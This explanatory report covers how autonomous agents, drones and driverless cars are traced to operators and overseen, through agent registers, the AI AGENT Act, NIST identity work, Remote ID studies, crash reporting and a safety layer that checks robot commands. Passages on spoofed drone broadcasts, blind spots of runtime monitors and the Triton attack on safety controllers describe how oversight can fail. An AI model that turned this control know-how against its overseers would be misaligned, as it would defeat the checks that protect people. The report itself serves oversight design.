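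Tracing an agent to its operator can also fail because the registered owner has left. The engineer who set up the routing agent may leave in May and still be listed in the register in December. The signatures are valid, but they lead to someone who can no longer stop the agent and may not know it is still running. The software house could prevent this by linking the register entry to its staff records, so that her departure suspends the agent's credentials unless someone else takes over the agent.

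Expiry dates on registrations can also lead to the untracked access they are meant to prevent. Suppose the dispatcher's registration expires on a Sunday and the server refuses its routes. To get the parcels moving, an engineer creates an API key, a fixed software password that may never expire. The firm renews the registration on Monday, but nobody deletes the key, which still allows untracked access. Warnings a month ahead and a few days of reduced permissions after the deadline would give the engineer less reason to bypass the expiry rule.

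Even an unbroken chain shows only who authorised what. A drone could crash because the weather agent underestimated the wind, the routing agent left too small a margin and the dispatcher ignored a warning, even though all three acted within their credentials. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary on proposed legislation, Goodman cites research finding that bad outcomes in systems of interacting agents cannot be traced back to the agents responsible. In the drone crash, the credentials would at least narrow the search to three companies, whose logs investigators could then request.

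### Who should keep the register?

With a public register, anyone who has an agent's identifier knows where to look it up, and the record survives if a company closes. But a government office would struggle to keep up with copies of agents that exist for an afternoon, and it could misuse its power to remove operators from the register. Goodman raises a related concern about the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire commissioners of independent agencies.

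Registration with the developer or platform would be faster, because a company that hosts a model can assign each copy an ID number as it starts. But it would miss agents that run on open-weight models without the developer's involvement. A developer also has a commercial reason to make registration easy for its customers. If the delivery firm changed supplier, its registration records would be split between two companies.

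The web uses a third arrangement, in which many organisations issue certificates to websites and a browser accepts any certificate that leads back to an authority it trusts. Browsers make billions of these checks every day, so the method works at scale. Its weakness is that one careless issuer can undermine trust in the rest. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, created false certificates for Google and other sites, and browser makers had to stop accepting all of DigiNotar's certificates.

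A public register combined with competing credential issuers would suit dangerous agents best. The register would hold information that changes slowly, such as the operator, the responsible manager and the type of agent. The issuers would provide short-lived credentials, each carrying the register number.

Credentials can't tie agents to operators if operators can opt out. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption would fail, partly because people hurt by a stranger's machine never had the chance to demand a credential and partly because some businesses would rather not ask for one. They would require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them, possibly only in high-risk fields at first. A criminal with an open-weight model and a home-made drone would still ignore the rule, but if every legitimate agent carried a credential, airspace services and equipment suppliers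 could refuse agents without one.

### The AI AGENT Act

A bill from Senator Mark Warner would create a federal register, though for a different kind of agent. He published a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill then went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

The June version of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers "custodial user agents", which a consumer authorises to shop, post or manage an account on a large online platform, meaning one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The platform would have to admit these agents on the same terms as the user, provided that the company offering the agent had registered with the FTC. The FTC could deregister a company that broke its duties. The platform could refuse agents from unregistered companies, agents that repeatedly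 facilitated fraud and agents whose user had withdrawn consent.

The bill's delegation rule would suit drones as well as shopping agents. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the receiving agent would take on the same duties. The bill would also give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to identify or write technical standards for revocable credentials, for checking an agent's identity and registration, and for communicating revocations in real time.

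Other provisions would be too weak for agents that can injure people. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner promises a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents" in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), but the draft lets the FTC accept a company's own statement that it complies. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. Agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions, except for records the user had told them to delete. That exception makes sense for shopping history, but it would let the operator of an AI-controlled crane erase the evidence of an accident.

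The delivery firm's dispatcher would fall outside the bill, since it flies the firm's own drones and doesn't manage a consumer's account on a platform. The bill envisages a separate way for agents to access platforms, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it also doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and appear to the platform as the user.

Goodman doubts that anyone can yet meet the requirement for reliable records, because there is no dependable way to explain why an agent acted as it did. This is a serious problem for judging whether an agent was loyal to its user, but it matters less for identification, because a server can check a signature without knowing the agent's reasoning.

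### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST began work on agent identity before the bill existed. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, and how to connect an agent's actions to a human authorisation. It also asked how to keep an agent's permissions to a minimum when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

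The paper proposes building on existing standards. OAuth issues tokens with limited permissions, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, already relies on it. SPIFFE gives running programs a cryptographic identity, and SCIM can create, update and revoke identities across many systems. The working scheme above would therefore need little new cryptography.

Progress since then has been slow. Galluzzo's (2026) announcement of a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses but still describes the demonstration project as planned. The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, has published a summary of the comments, and its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

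The project's scope is also narrow. It would start with agents inside an organisation and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. Its suggested uses are office work, cybersecurity and software development. It could help the delivery firm track its own thirty copies, but it wouldn't help a school find out whose agent had sent the drone overhead.

### From one drone to a named person

Suppose drone 117 is hovering over a schoolyard and a resident calls the police. An officer picks up the drone's Remote ID broadcast. The table shows the records that link the broadcast to a person. The times are assumptions, chosen to show how much the search time depends on whether the records share reference numbers.

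| Record | What it shows | Time if records are linked | Time if staff search by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone register | The delivery firm owns drone 117 | 3 minutes | 1 day |
| Firm's flight record | The route came with D-12/7's credential | 1 minute | Half a day |
| Issuer's credential record | The firm authorised D-12/7 to command drones 101 to 150 | 1 minute | 2 days |
| Agent register | The manager who answers for D-12, and the duty telephone number | 1 minute | Half a day |
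| **Total** | | **6 minutes** | **4 days** |

Six minutes is too slow to prevent a collision, but it may be quick enough to reach someone while the drone is still hovering. If the drone register also held the duty number, the officer could cut the time to about three minutes plus the call, because a supervisor can recall drone 117 before anyone knows which copy of the agent sent it.

The other records then help the firm decide how much of its fleet to ground. If only D-12/7 is faulty, it can ground fifty drones and keep 150 flying. If all thirty copies run the same faulty version, it has to ground all 200. If the second row held a shared account, the firm couldn't tell these two cases apart and would have to ground all 200 to be safe.

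The manager in the last row may not have made the mistake. A clerk might have typed a bad instruction, or an engineer might have widened the agent's permissions. The manager's job is to answer the telephone, preserve the records and find out who made the mistake. How long the firm keeps those records also matters, because in Arbel and colleagues' story the investigators arrive after three months. A firm that had deleted its credential records after thirty days could tell them only that it owned the drone.

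## Tracking drones by broadcast identification

The search for the schoolyard drone's owner began with a message broadcast by the drone's transmitter. In the United States, almost every drone that needs registration must broadcast such messages, known as Remote ID, throughout its flight. This makes Remote ID the fullest test so far of tracking dangerous machines in real time. Much of the evidence on how it performs comes from *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025), the final report of the A50 project run by ASSURE, an alliance of universities that does drone research for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

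### What a drone transmits

The FAA published the Remote ID rule in January 2021. Operators had to comply from September 2023, but the agency held off enforcement until March 2024, partly because add-on transmitters were hard to get. Many new drones have a transmitter built in. The owner of an older drone can attach a small separate transmitter, called a broadcast module. A drone with neither may fly only at FAA-approved sites.

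At least once a second, the drone must transmit an identifier, its position, altitude and velocity, and the time. A built-in transmitter also sends the control station's position and an emergency status. An add-on module sends the take-off point instead, so an officer who goes there may find that the pilot has left. The drone's reported position must be accurate to within 100 feet and its altitude to within 150 feet.

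The transmitters use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so people nearby can pick up the message with an ordinary phone and the right app. The phone shows a serial number or a temporary session number, but no name. Only the FAA can match the number to its register, and it shares the result with police and national security agencies on request. A resident near the school could see where drone 117 and its control station were, but would need the police to find out that the delivery firm owned it.

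### Local broadcast or a network?

The FAA could have required drones to report over the internet instead. Under that design, drone 117 would send its position over a mobile network to a service provider, and an authorised user anywhere could see it. An advisory committee considered both designs in 2017 and failed to agree. The FAA later dropped a proposed network requirement after public opposition and technical difficulties. A federal appeals court upheld the broadcast rule against a privacy challenge in *Brennan v. Dickson*.

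The agency argued that broadcasting is cheaper and simpler, works without an internet connection, and is less likely to be disabled everywhere by a single failure or attack. Those are good reasons, but a broadcast leaves no record unless a receiver is in range. If drone 117 crosses a district without receivers, nobody can later show that it was there.

### A year of listening in Indiana and Florida

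The A50 researchers used seven receivers in Indianapolis, Fishers, Columbus and Terre Haute, Indiana, and Daytona Beach, Florida. They collected data from November 2023 to November 2024, though not every receiver ran for the whole period. They wanted to include large airports but couldn't get access, so the sample doesn't represent the country.

Remote ID doesn't mark where one flight ends and the next begins, so the team treated detections of the same drone at least 20 minutes apart as separate flights. This gave 6,311 flights, 6,037 of them with altitude data.

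Two-thirds of the messages came from within a mile of the receiver, and more than 99.5% from within ten miles. The team never flew a test drone at known distances, so nobody knows how many messages the receivers missed, and these figures can't be read as detection rates. About 11.5% of the messages came from within a tenth of a mile. That circle has one-hundredth of the area of the one-mile circle but produced about a sixth of its messages. Either drones flew unusually often beside the receivers, or reception got much worse with distance over the first mile.

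The number of receivers needed to cover a city depends on their range. Pierce Aerospace, which built the receivers, estimates a range of about 3 nautical miles in built-up areas and 7 in the countryside. Even if their coverage circles fitted together without gaps or overlap, a city of 300 square miles would need about eight receivers with a range of 3 nautical miles, or about 95 with a range of one mile.

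SkySafe is trying to fill the gap with volunteers. It sells people a $949 sensor and rewards them with points for the data their sensors collect, according to Flying's *Could a Community Drone Detection Network Bolster Airspace Safety?* At that price, 95 sensors would cost about $90,000, which a city could afford. But volunteers will probably put the sensors where they live, which may not be where a drone could do the most damage.

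### High flights and short flights

US drones must generally stay below 400 feet. In A50, 22.4% of flights went higher at some point, including 12.9% that reached 500 feet or more, where routine crewed air traffic begins. Only about 14% of messages came from above 400 feet, so drones spent a smaller share of their time there than the share of flights would suggest.

Some of these flights were probably legal. A commercial drone may fly higher near a tall building, and some operators have waivers. The rule also allows altitude readings to be off by 150 feet, so the 573 flights recorded between 400 and 500 feet are weak evidence of violations. The 781 flights recorded above 500 feet are stronger evidence.

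Of the 4,351 flights with a usable duration, 38.3% lasted less than five minutes and nearly 90% less than 35. ASSURE concluded that such short flights may leave little time to intervene. It also described flights under five minutes as the majority, but in its data they were only the largest group. More than a third of the flights would have ended before the six-minute search in the schoolyard example was complete. Some may have lasted longer than recorded, because a receiver can only time the part of a flight that it picks up.

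Half the flights stayed within about 620 feet of the operator, so an officer who received the control station's position could often have walked over to the pilot. The position is less helpful when a software agent runs the fleet, because the control station may be an office across town where nobody knows why the agent chose the route.

### One crash, and two flights nobody could explain

The A50 data include a crash. On 15 February 2024, a DJI Mini 3 weighing about 249 grams hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis at about 658 feet. Its broadcast had switched to emergency status 73 seconds into the flight, and the researchers believe the drone was automatically returning to its operator. It fell for 8.3 seconds and reached 29.5 metres per second:

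*½ × 0.249 kg × (29.5 m/s)² ≈ 108 joules*

That is well above the 80 joules used to set the registration threshold, which assumes a slower fall. A hobbyist could still have flown this drone without registering it. The researchers used the stored messages to identify the drone and reconstruct its fall, but could not determine from them why it hit the building.

Another case shows that identifying a drone doesn't settle whether it has permission to be there. On 24 July 2024, the FAA restricted flights over part of Indianapolis for a VIP visit. The receivers picked up two drones inside the area during the restriction. The researchers suspected that one was a police drone because it had a clear view of the protected site. They thought the other was less likely to be one because its view was poor, but they couldn't confirm either guess.

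The researchers had the same problem near airports, where pilots can get permission to fly through an automated FAA system called LAANC. They matched 53% of flights in controlled airspace at Daytona Beach to a LAANC approval, 32% at Terre Haute and 19% at Columbus. The other flights may have been illegal, or their operators may have held another kind of permission that doesn't appear in LAANC.

### How many drones take part?

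In April 2025, the FAA told the A50 team that 207,665 of 415,095 commercial drone registrations (50%) and 139,166 of 456,169 recreational ones (31%) listed Remote ID equipment. Nobody checked whether the drones were transmitting, so these figures don't measure compliance in flight. Press reports have given percentages close to the FAA's as compliance rates, saying that about half of commercial drones and a third of recreational ones comply with Remote ID.

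The true shares could be higher, since an owner may buy a drone with a built-in transmitter and not update the registration. ASSURE thinks such delays are very likely. The shares could also be lower, because a listed transmitter may be broken and the calculation leaves out unregistered drones.

The percentages depend heavily on the denominator. An FAA forecast put the 2025 fleet at about 1.03 million commercial and 1.85 million recreational drones. The same registrations equal about 20% of the commercial fleet and 8% of the recreational fleet. The recreational figure is probably too low, because a recreational registration belongs to the flyer and can cover several drones.

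The A50 receivers detect only drones that broadcast, so they can't be used to count those that don't. A better test would be to put radar or cameras beside the receivers and count the drones seen by radar or camera that have no matching broadcast. Because radar misses some small drones, this count would be a minimum.

### The follow-on study

A83, the successor project, began in November 2024 and covers more urban areas. It also uses sensors that pick up the position broadcasts of crewed aircraft, so researchers can study close encounters. Preliminary findings in ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic (A83_A11L.UAS.122)* are similar to A50's, with most flights low, slow, short and close to the operator.

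Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* quotes the main figures from the project's 2025 annual report. Only 5.3% of operations took place above 500 feet, and 92.6% were within half a nautical mile of the operator. Nearly half the telemetry came from drones that were hovering. A hovering drone does less damage in a collision than a fast one, but pilots find it harder to see because they notice movement.

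The most worrying figure is that 58% of operations exceeded the altitude limits on the FAA's maps of airspace around airports. DroneXL (2026) takes this to mean 58% of flights inside the mapped areas, which makes sense because the limits don't exist elsewhere. Those areas had 39.1% of operations, so about 23% of all operations would have exceeded a limit. Some operators may have had special approval to fly higher, as the limits only mark how high the FAA will authorise flights without further safety analysis.

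DJI, a Chinese manufacturer, made more than 96% of the drones that the A83 sensors detected. Its share of all drones may be lower, because DJI built in transmitters early, which makes its drones easier to detect. Even so, DJI's software decisions can affect most of the drones that authorities can track. In January 2025, DJI stopped blocking its drones from entering restricted areas in the United States and began warning pilots instead. ASSURE expects more incursions as a result, which would make Remote ID more important. But a future DJI update could improve the security of most broadcasts at once.

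### From a serial number to an owner

A serial number helps the police during a flight only if they can get the owner's name quickly. *Drones* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that police had no quick way to do this. The tribal, state and local police forces that the auditors contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was building an interface for looking up owners, and the Department of Homeland Security was building an app to connect to it, but neither agency had a plan or timeline for releasing its part.

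GAO made four recommendations, and by its latest updates the agencies had carried out two of them.

| Recommendation | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| FAA should help police use Remote ID | Done: in March, officials showed police an app that displays registration data for drones nearby |
| FAA should plan the release of its lookup interface | Done: the interface, called DiSCVR, now exists |
| Homeland Security should plan the release of its app | Open: the department expected to finish by August 2025, and had not answered GAO's January 2026 request for news |
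| FAA should find a way to provide real-time data over a network | Open: the FAA is relying on its coming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight |

DiSCVR gives authorised users information about registration, compliance and flight authorisation. The flight authorisation data could help an officer tell whether a drone has permission to be where it is, which the researchers in Indianapolis could not determine. But the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access. A demonstration at one conference also doesn't show that an ordinary patrol officer can look up a drone during a shift, and knowing who owns a drone doesn't give that officer the legal power to bring it down.

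Air traffic controllers have even less information. Their radars usually can't detect small drones reliably, and ASSURE found that Remote ID receivers are not widely available to them. They mostly learn of a drone when a pilot reports one or an operator calls.

The fourth recommendation matters most for the delivery firm, whose drones fly far out of sight. Commercial drone groups told GAO that local broadcasts can't support traffic management for such flights. The FAA had expected companies to add network reporting voluntarily, but a commercial group reported little willingness to develop it in addition to the required broadcast. The FAA reopened its draft rule for comments in February 2026 and had not issued the final rule when it updated GAO in May.

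### Why a broadcast can't be taken at its word

The rule doesn't require a drone's messages to include proof that they are genuine. Someone with suitable radio equipment could broadcast messages for a drone that doesn't exist, use another drone's identity or repeat an old message. The police might then investigate an innocent operator, or ignore an illegal flight because it appeared to belong to a legitimate company. If the false message used drone 117's number, the chain of records from the schoolyard to the duty manager would lead to the wrong firm, even if every step worked as intended.

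The technical standard behind Remote ID includes an optional digital signature, but observers need a continuous internet connection to check it, and it requires a lot of computing for the small chips in many transmitters. *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs less computing, in which the drone reveals the key to each message only after sending the message. Europe's Galileo navigation satellites already use the underlying technique, called TESLA.

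It relies on a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Before take-off, the pilot's phone picks a random secret number and applies the function *H* to it again and again. This produces a chain of keys, in which each key gives the one before it:

*Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ)*

The chain ends at *K₀*. The phone sends *K₀*, the start time, and the identities of the drone and operator to a trusted server, then loads the other keys onto the drone. A 20-minute flight with a new key every second needs about 1,200 keys of 32 bytes each, or roughly 38 kilobytes.

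In second 300, for example, the drone broadcasts its position with a short code calculated from the message and *K₃₀₀*. It also reveals *K₂₉₉*, the key from the previous second. A receiver stores the message until second 301, when the drone reveals *K₃₀₀* and the receiver can recalculate the code. If the two codes don't match, someone has altered or invented the message.

The receiver must also check that the key belongs to the registered flight. It applies *H* to *K₃₀₀* 300 times and compares the result with the *K₀* on the server. It then uses the start time to confirm that *K₃₀₀* was still secret when the message arrived. An impostor who hears *K₃₀₀* in second 301 is too late to use it, and can't work out *K₃₀₁* without reversing *H*. If the receiver misses a broadcast, it can calculate the missing key from the next key it receives. It doesn't need a constant connection to the server because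 it can contact the server later.

On a cheap chip common in Remote ID modules, calculating the code took 10 milliseconds. A digital signature of equal strength took 1.2 seconds, which is too slow for a drone that must broadcast every second. The new method added 68 bytes to each message, compared with at least 139 for the signature.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method because Veara and colleagues chose a very high level of security. Widely used signatures with about half as many bits of security take up 64 bytes and need less computing, so the saving in message size could disappear in practice. Delayed keys would still limit the damage if someone captured a drone, because they would get only the unused keys for that flight, whereas a stolen signing key could compromise future flights as well.

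The researchers tested the security in a simulation. Four drones had to swap corners of a 40-metre square, using one another's broadcasts to avoid collisions. When five false drones appeared in the broadcasts, all four real drones changed course, although none collided. With the new checks in place, the real drones ignored ten false ones and flew as planned. The test used a simulated computer network instead of real radio, where interference and lost messages would make the job harder.

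A receiver also has to wait for the key before it can check a drone's latest message, and in that time a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 15 metres. The delay hardly matters when a police officer is looking up an owner, but it could matter when another drone is on a collision course. The delivery firm would also need a server in place of the phone, since no pilot stands beside each of its 200 drones.

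### Checking the claimed position

Authentication shows who sent a message, but the position in it may still be wrong. If false satellite signals cause a drone's navigation receiver to calculate the wrong position, the drone will broadcast that position with a valid authentication code. Veara and colleagues treat this problem as out of scope.

An independent check is to compare the strength of the radio signal with the position in the message. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If receiver A is at distance *d(A)* from the drone and receiver B at distance *d(B)*, the signal should be stronger at A by

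*20 × log₁₀(d(B) / d(A)) decibels*

Suppose a drone reports a position 100 metres from receiver A and 1,000 metres from receiver B. Its signal should be 20 decibels stronger at A, or 100 times the power. If both receivers measure about the same strength, the transmitter is probably about equally far from both, and the reported position is suspect.

A single receiver can't check a drone's reported position well from signal strength because it doesn't know how powerful the transmitter is. The rule sets no minimum power, and ASSURE noticed wide differences between manufacturers. Comparing the signal strength at two receivers removes that unknown. Buildings and the angle of the antenna still distort the signal, and an error of 10 decibels changes the estimated ratio of distances by a factor of about three. A monitor should therefore compare many messages as the drone moves, and treat a mismatch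 as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of a false position.

The A50 receivers already recorded signal strength, so the check wouldn't need new data from the drone. However, at least two receivers must pick up the same broadcast, and only two of the five A50 locations had more than one receiver, so more would be needed.

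## Tracking vehicles, robots and industrial systems

A driverless car has a number plate, but it doesn't broadcast its position to people nearby as a drone does. It sends its position and much other data to the company that runs it over a private connection. Police and regulators learn only what the company shares, what the law requires it to report and what witnesses notice. Most robots and industrial plants are monitored the same way.

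### What a driverless car records and sends

A car's cameras, radar and laser scanners produce too much data to send over a mobile network, so most of it stays on board. California's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses driverless cars, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a recorder that saves the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. This recorder must be separate from any other that the law requires, and the company must keep the data for three years. Thirty seconds is usually enough to show when the sensors picked up an obstacle and how the software responded, since a car at 65 miles an hour covers about 870 metres in that time. But if a car drives between two road workers without touching either, the recorder rule doesn't require anyone to keep the data.

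The company receives a smaller stream of telemetry live, including position, speed and faults, with camera pictures when a person needs them. Staff use it to find stuck cars and to help the software in confusing situations. In remote assistance, the car sends a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and a person answers or suggests a path. The software still controls the steering and brakes.

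A remote driver steers the car from a distance, which is riskier. If the video arrives 0.2 seconds late, a car travelling at 25 miles an hour moves more than two metres before the driver sees it. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla crash report to the federal regulator that is formally classified as a remote-operator collision.

Remote assistance can also run short of staff. If each of 1,000 cars needed one minute of help every two hours, about eight assistants could handle the requests, provided they were evenly spread. If something confused every car at once and each needed a minute of help every five minutes, the company would need 200 assistants. Something similar happened in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, wrote afterwards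 that its cars had sent a surge of requests to confirm what to do at junctions where the lights were out, and that slow answers had added to the congestion.

Emergency crews need to reach the company too. In July 2026, the head of the federal regulator told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the state had adopted that April. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can also send a company the boundaries of an emergency area, without needing to know where any of its cars are, and the company then has two minutes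 to direct its cars out. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may take longer to leave.

### What companies must report, and when

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which is in effect from June 2025 until April 2028. The order covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company therefore can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed control to a person just before the impact.

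The company has five calendar days to report a driverless-car crash if someone is killed or sent to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag goes off or a vehicle needs a tow. It must report a lesser crash by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. It must also report a crash with less damage by then if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. If a car scrapes a bollard on 1 September and the company learns of it that day, the report is due on 15 October, 44 days later.

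Both deadlines start when the company learns of the crash, even if only from an unverified news story or customer complaint. Late or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its case for continuing the scheme, says that the agency often didn't follow up for several days and that most companies contacted it at once about notable crashes. That is a reasonable argument for a longer deadline if the purpose is to find defects, but it also shows that the scheme isn't live monitoring. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), so a fleet of that size would complete about 360,000 rides in five days.

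NHTSA publishes most of each report, but a company may ask it to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. An outsider would most need these details to work out whether other cars share the fault.

The crash order does not cover a car that breaks a traffic law without hitting anything. NHTSA can still investigate, and in November 2026 it was examining whether a Waymo software fix had worked, after reports that Waymo's taxis were still illegally passing stopped school buses. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that nearly 2,900 cars were under scrutiny.

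California's 2026 rules cover more of these near misses. Companies must report system failures, hard braking, cars that get stuck, and distance driven. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation, and the company has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour. A company must get its permit changed before it makes any of seven kinds of alteration, such as operating on different days. The water plant needed a similar rule when its agent's permissions grew.

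### Waymo and the closure on Route 101

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The DMV called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard. The problem had recurred despite a restriction and corrective steps that followed similar incidents on 18 May.

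*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covered both commercial service and driverless testing. It remains in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo complied and also chose to pause freeway rides in its other markets. By its own count, it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets, and *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that tests with trained specialists would continue.

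Most of what the public learned came from the regulator or the company. The DMV gave the locations, the number of cars at the closure and its finding that there was a hazard, though its order became public only on 17 November, six days after it took effect. Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted. The highway patrol incident was easier for outsiders to judge, because a widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic in all lanes. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions the clip among the events behind the decision.

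Waymo holds the data that would best explain why the cars entered the closure. If they arrived several minutes apart, an alert from the first should have been enough to reroute the other two, so live monitoring was partly at fault. If they arrived close together, only better perception or an accurate feed of road closures would have helped.

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported. Outsiders can check part of this result because the crash reports are largely public, but it also depends on Waymo's mileage figures and its choice of comparable drivers.

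The statistic is consistent with the DMV's finding, because a car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone adds miles to Waymo's record but no injuries. An average over all roads can also hide a problem on freeways. A regulator that saw only injury crashes would have had no reason to act in November.

### A checkpoint between the agent and the robot

Waymo develops the software it operates, but a factory may buy a robot arm from one company and the agent that commands it from another. The factory therefore needs its own way to check what the agent is doing. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate software layer that every command must pass through.

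Suppose an agent has to fetch an object from a workspace that people share. It requests a skill, such as "grasp", instead of moving the motors directly. The skill comes from a list that states each skill's required permissions, its risk and whether the robot can undo it. The layer checks whether the robot may use that skill in this setting, then whether this request follows the rules, which may require a person's approval. In this example, it allows the grasp but reduces the force and speed. While the arm moves, a monitoring program compares the telemetry with the rules. If someone walks up, it pauses the arm and alerts a supervisor. If the grip slips, a recovery program moves the object to a safe position. The layer logs each step.

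Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the motors without passing both initial checks. The proof assumes that the motors accept commands only from the layer. On a real robot, a forgotten maintenance login would break that assumption.

Simulated tests of the design used a robot arm on a mobile base, with six skills and four settings that ranged from a relaxed test area to a space shared with people. Each method went through 1,000 trials. Half included an action the agent had no permission for, and the rest introduced a problem during the movement, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

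| Method | Forbidden actions blocked | Problems detected during movement | Problems that continued | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Fixed rules before each action | 60% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 60% | 35% | 65% | 58% |
| Imitations of two earlier filters, AutoRT and RoboGuard | 96% | 0% | 100% | 32% and 38% |
| Full layer | 96% | 61% | 22% | 91% |

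The earlier filters blocked as many forbidden actions as the full layer, but they detected nothing once the arm was moving. This supports the case for continuous monitoring, though the result was almost guaranteed because those filters have no component that monitors the arm during motion.

The 61% detection rate is of little use for judging real robots. The simulated watcher notices each problem with a preset probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the setting, instead of using sensors. Those probabilities average 0.6, so the result mostly repeats the input. When the researchers set the probability to 1, detection rose to 96%. They warn that a more sensitive watcher raises more false alarms, but they didn't measure how many.

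The monitor caught only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close to the robot. It checked for people in only one of the four settings, the shared space, where it probably caught most intrusions. The lack of checks elsewhere matters because the robot is least prepared for a visitor who wanders into an area meant to be empty.

Repeated checks can make up for a weak watcher. If a problem lasts for *k* checks and the watcher has a probability *s* of noticing it each time, the chance of noticing it at least once is

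*1 − (1 − s)ᵏ*

With *s* = 0.3 and ten checks, that comes to 97%. But the formula holds only if the checks are independent. If a box blocks the camera's view of a person, all ten checks will miss them.

The simulation also did not test human approval. The layer blocked every risky request that lacked approval, but the approvals were generated at random, not decided by a supervisor who might be tired or in a hurry. Some newer robots run on models that turn camera images directly into movement, without separate skills that a layer could check. For these robots, Qin and colleagues suggest limiting speed and reach.

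### Limits that hold whatever the agent does

A separate software layer is too slow for control loops that must respond in under a millisecond. For these, Qin and colleagues would build safety into the controller or a hardware interlock, a device that physically prevents a dangerous action. Industrial plants use the same approach for slower processes, because a limit in the controller works without anyone having to figure out why a command is wrong.

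The water plant whose agent can set chemical doses treats 10 million litres a day with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or 20 kilograms a day. If the agent sets the feed to 200 kilograms a day, the water could contain 20 milligrams per litre, five times the US limit of 4. A controller that caps the feed at 40 kilograms a day would keep the water within the limit. But if demand halves to 5 million litres, the same 40 kilograms would produce 8 milligrams per litre. The plant should therefore limit the dose per litre and have a separate chlorine sensor downstream that can shut off the feed.

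In 2021, the setting for sodium hydroxide at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change as it happened and reversed it. Officials first blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later said it was probably an employee's mistake. A fixed limit on the setting would have blocked the change in either case, and it would block the same change by an AI agent.

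The limit has to be independent of whatever it guards against. Suppose the agent orders a dangerous dose ten times a year and the limit fails to stop one in a thousand of these orders. A dangerous dose would then get through about once a century. But if one of the ten orders each year results from a faulty sensor that the limit also relies on, the limit would fail along with the agent, and a dangerous dose would get through about once a year.

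Attackers can deliberately remove a safety system's independence. In 2017, malware known as Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, partly because someone had left a physical key in the position that allows reprogramming. An agent's credential should never allow it to change its safety limits, and keeping the physical key in a locked drawer enforces this better than a software permission.

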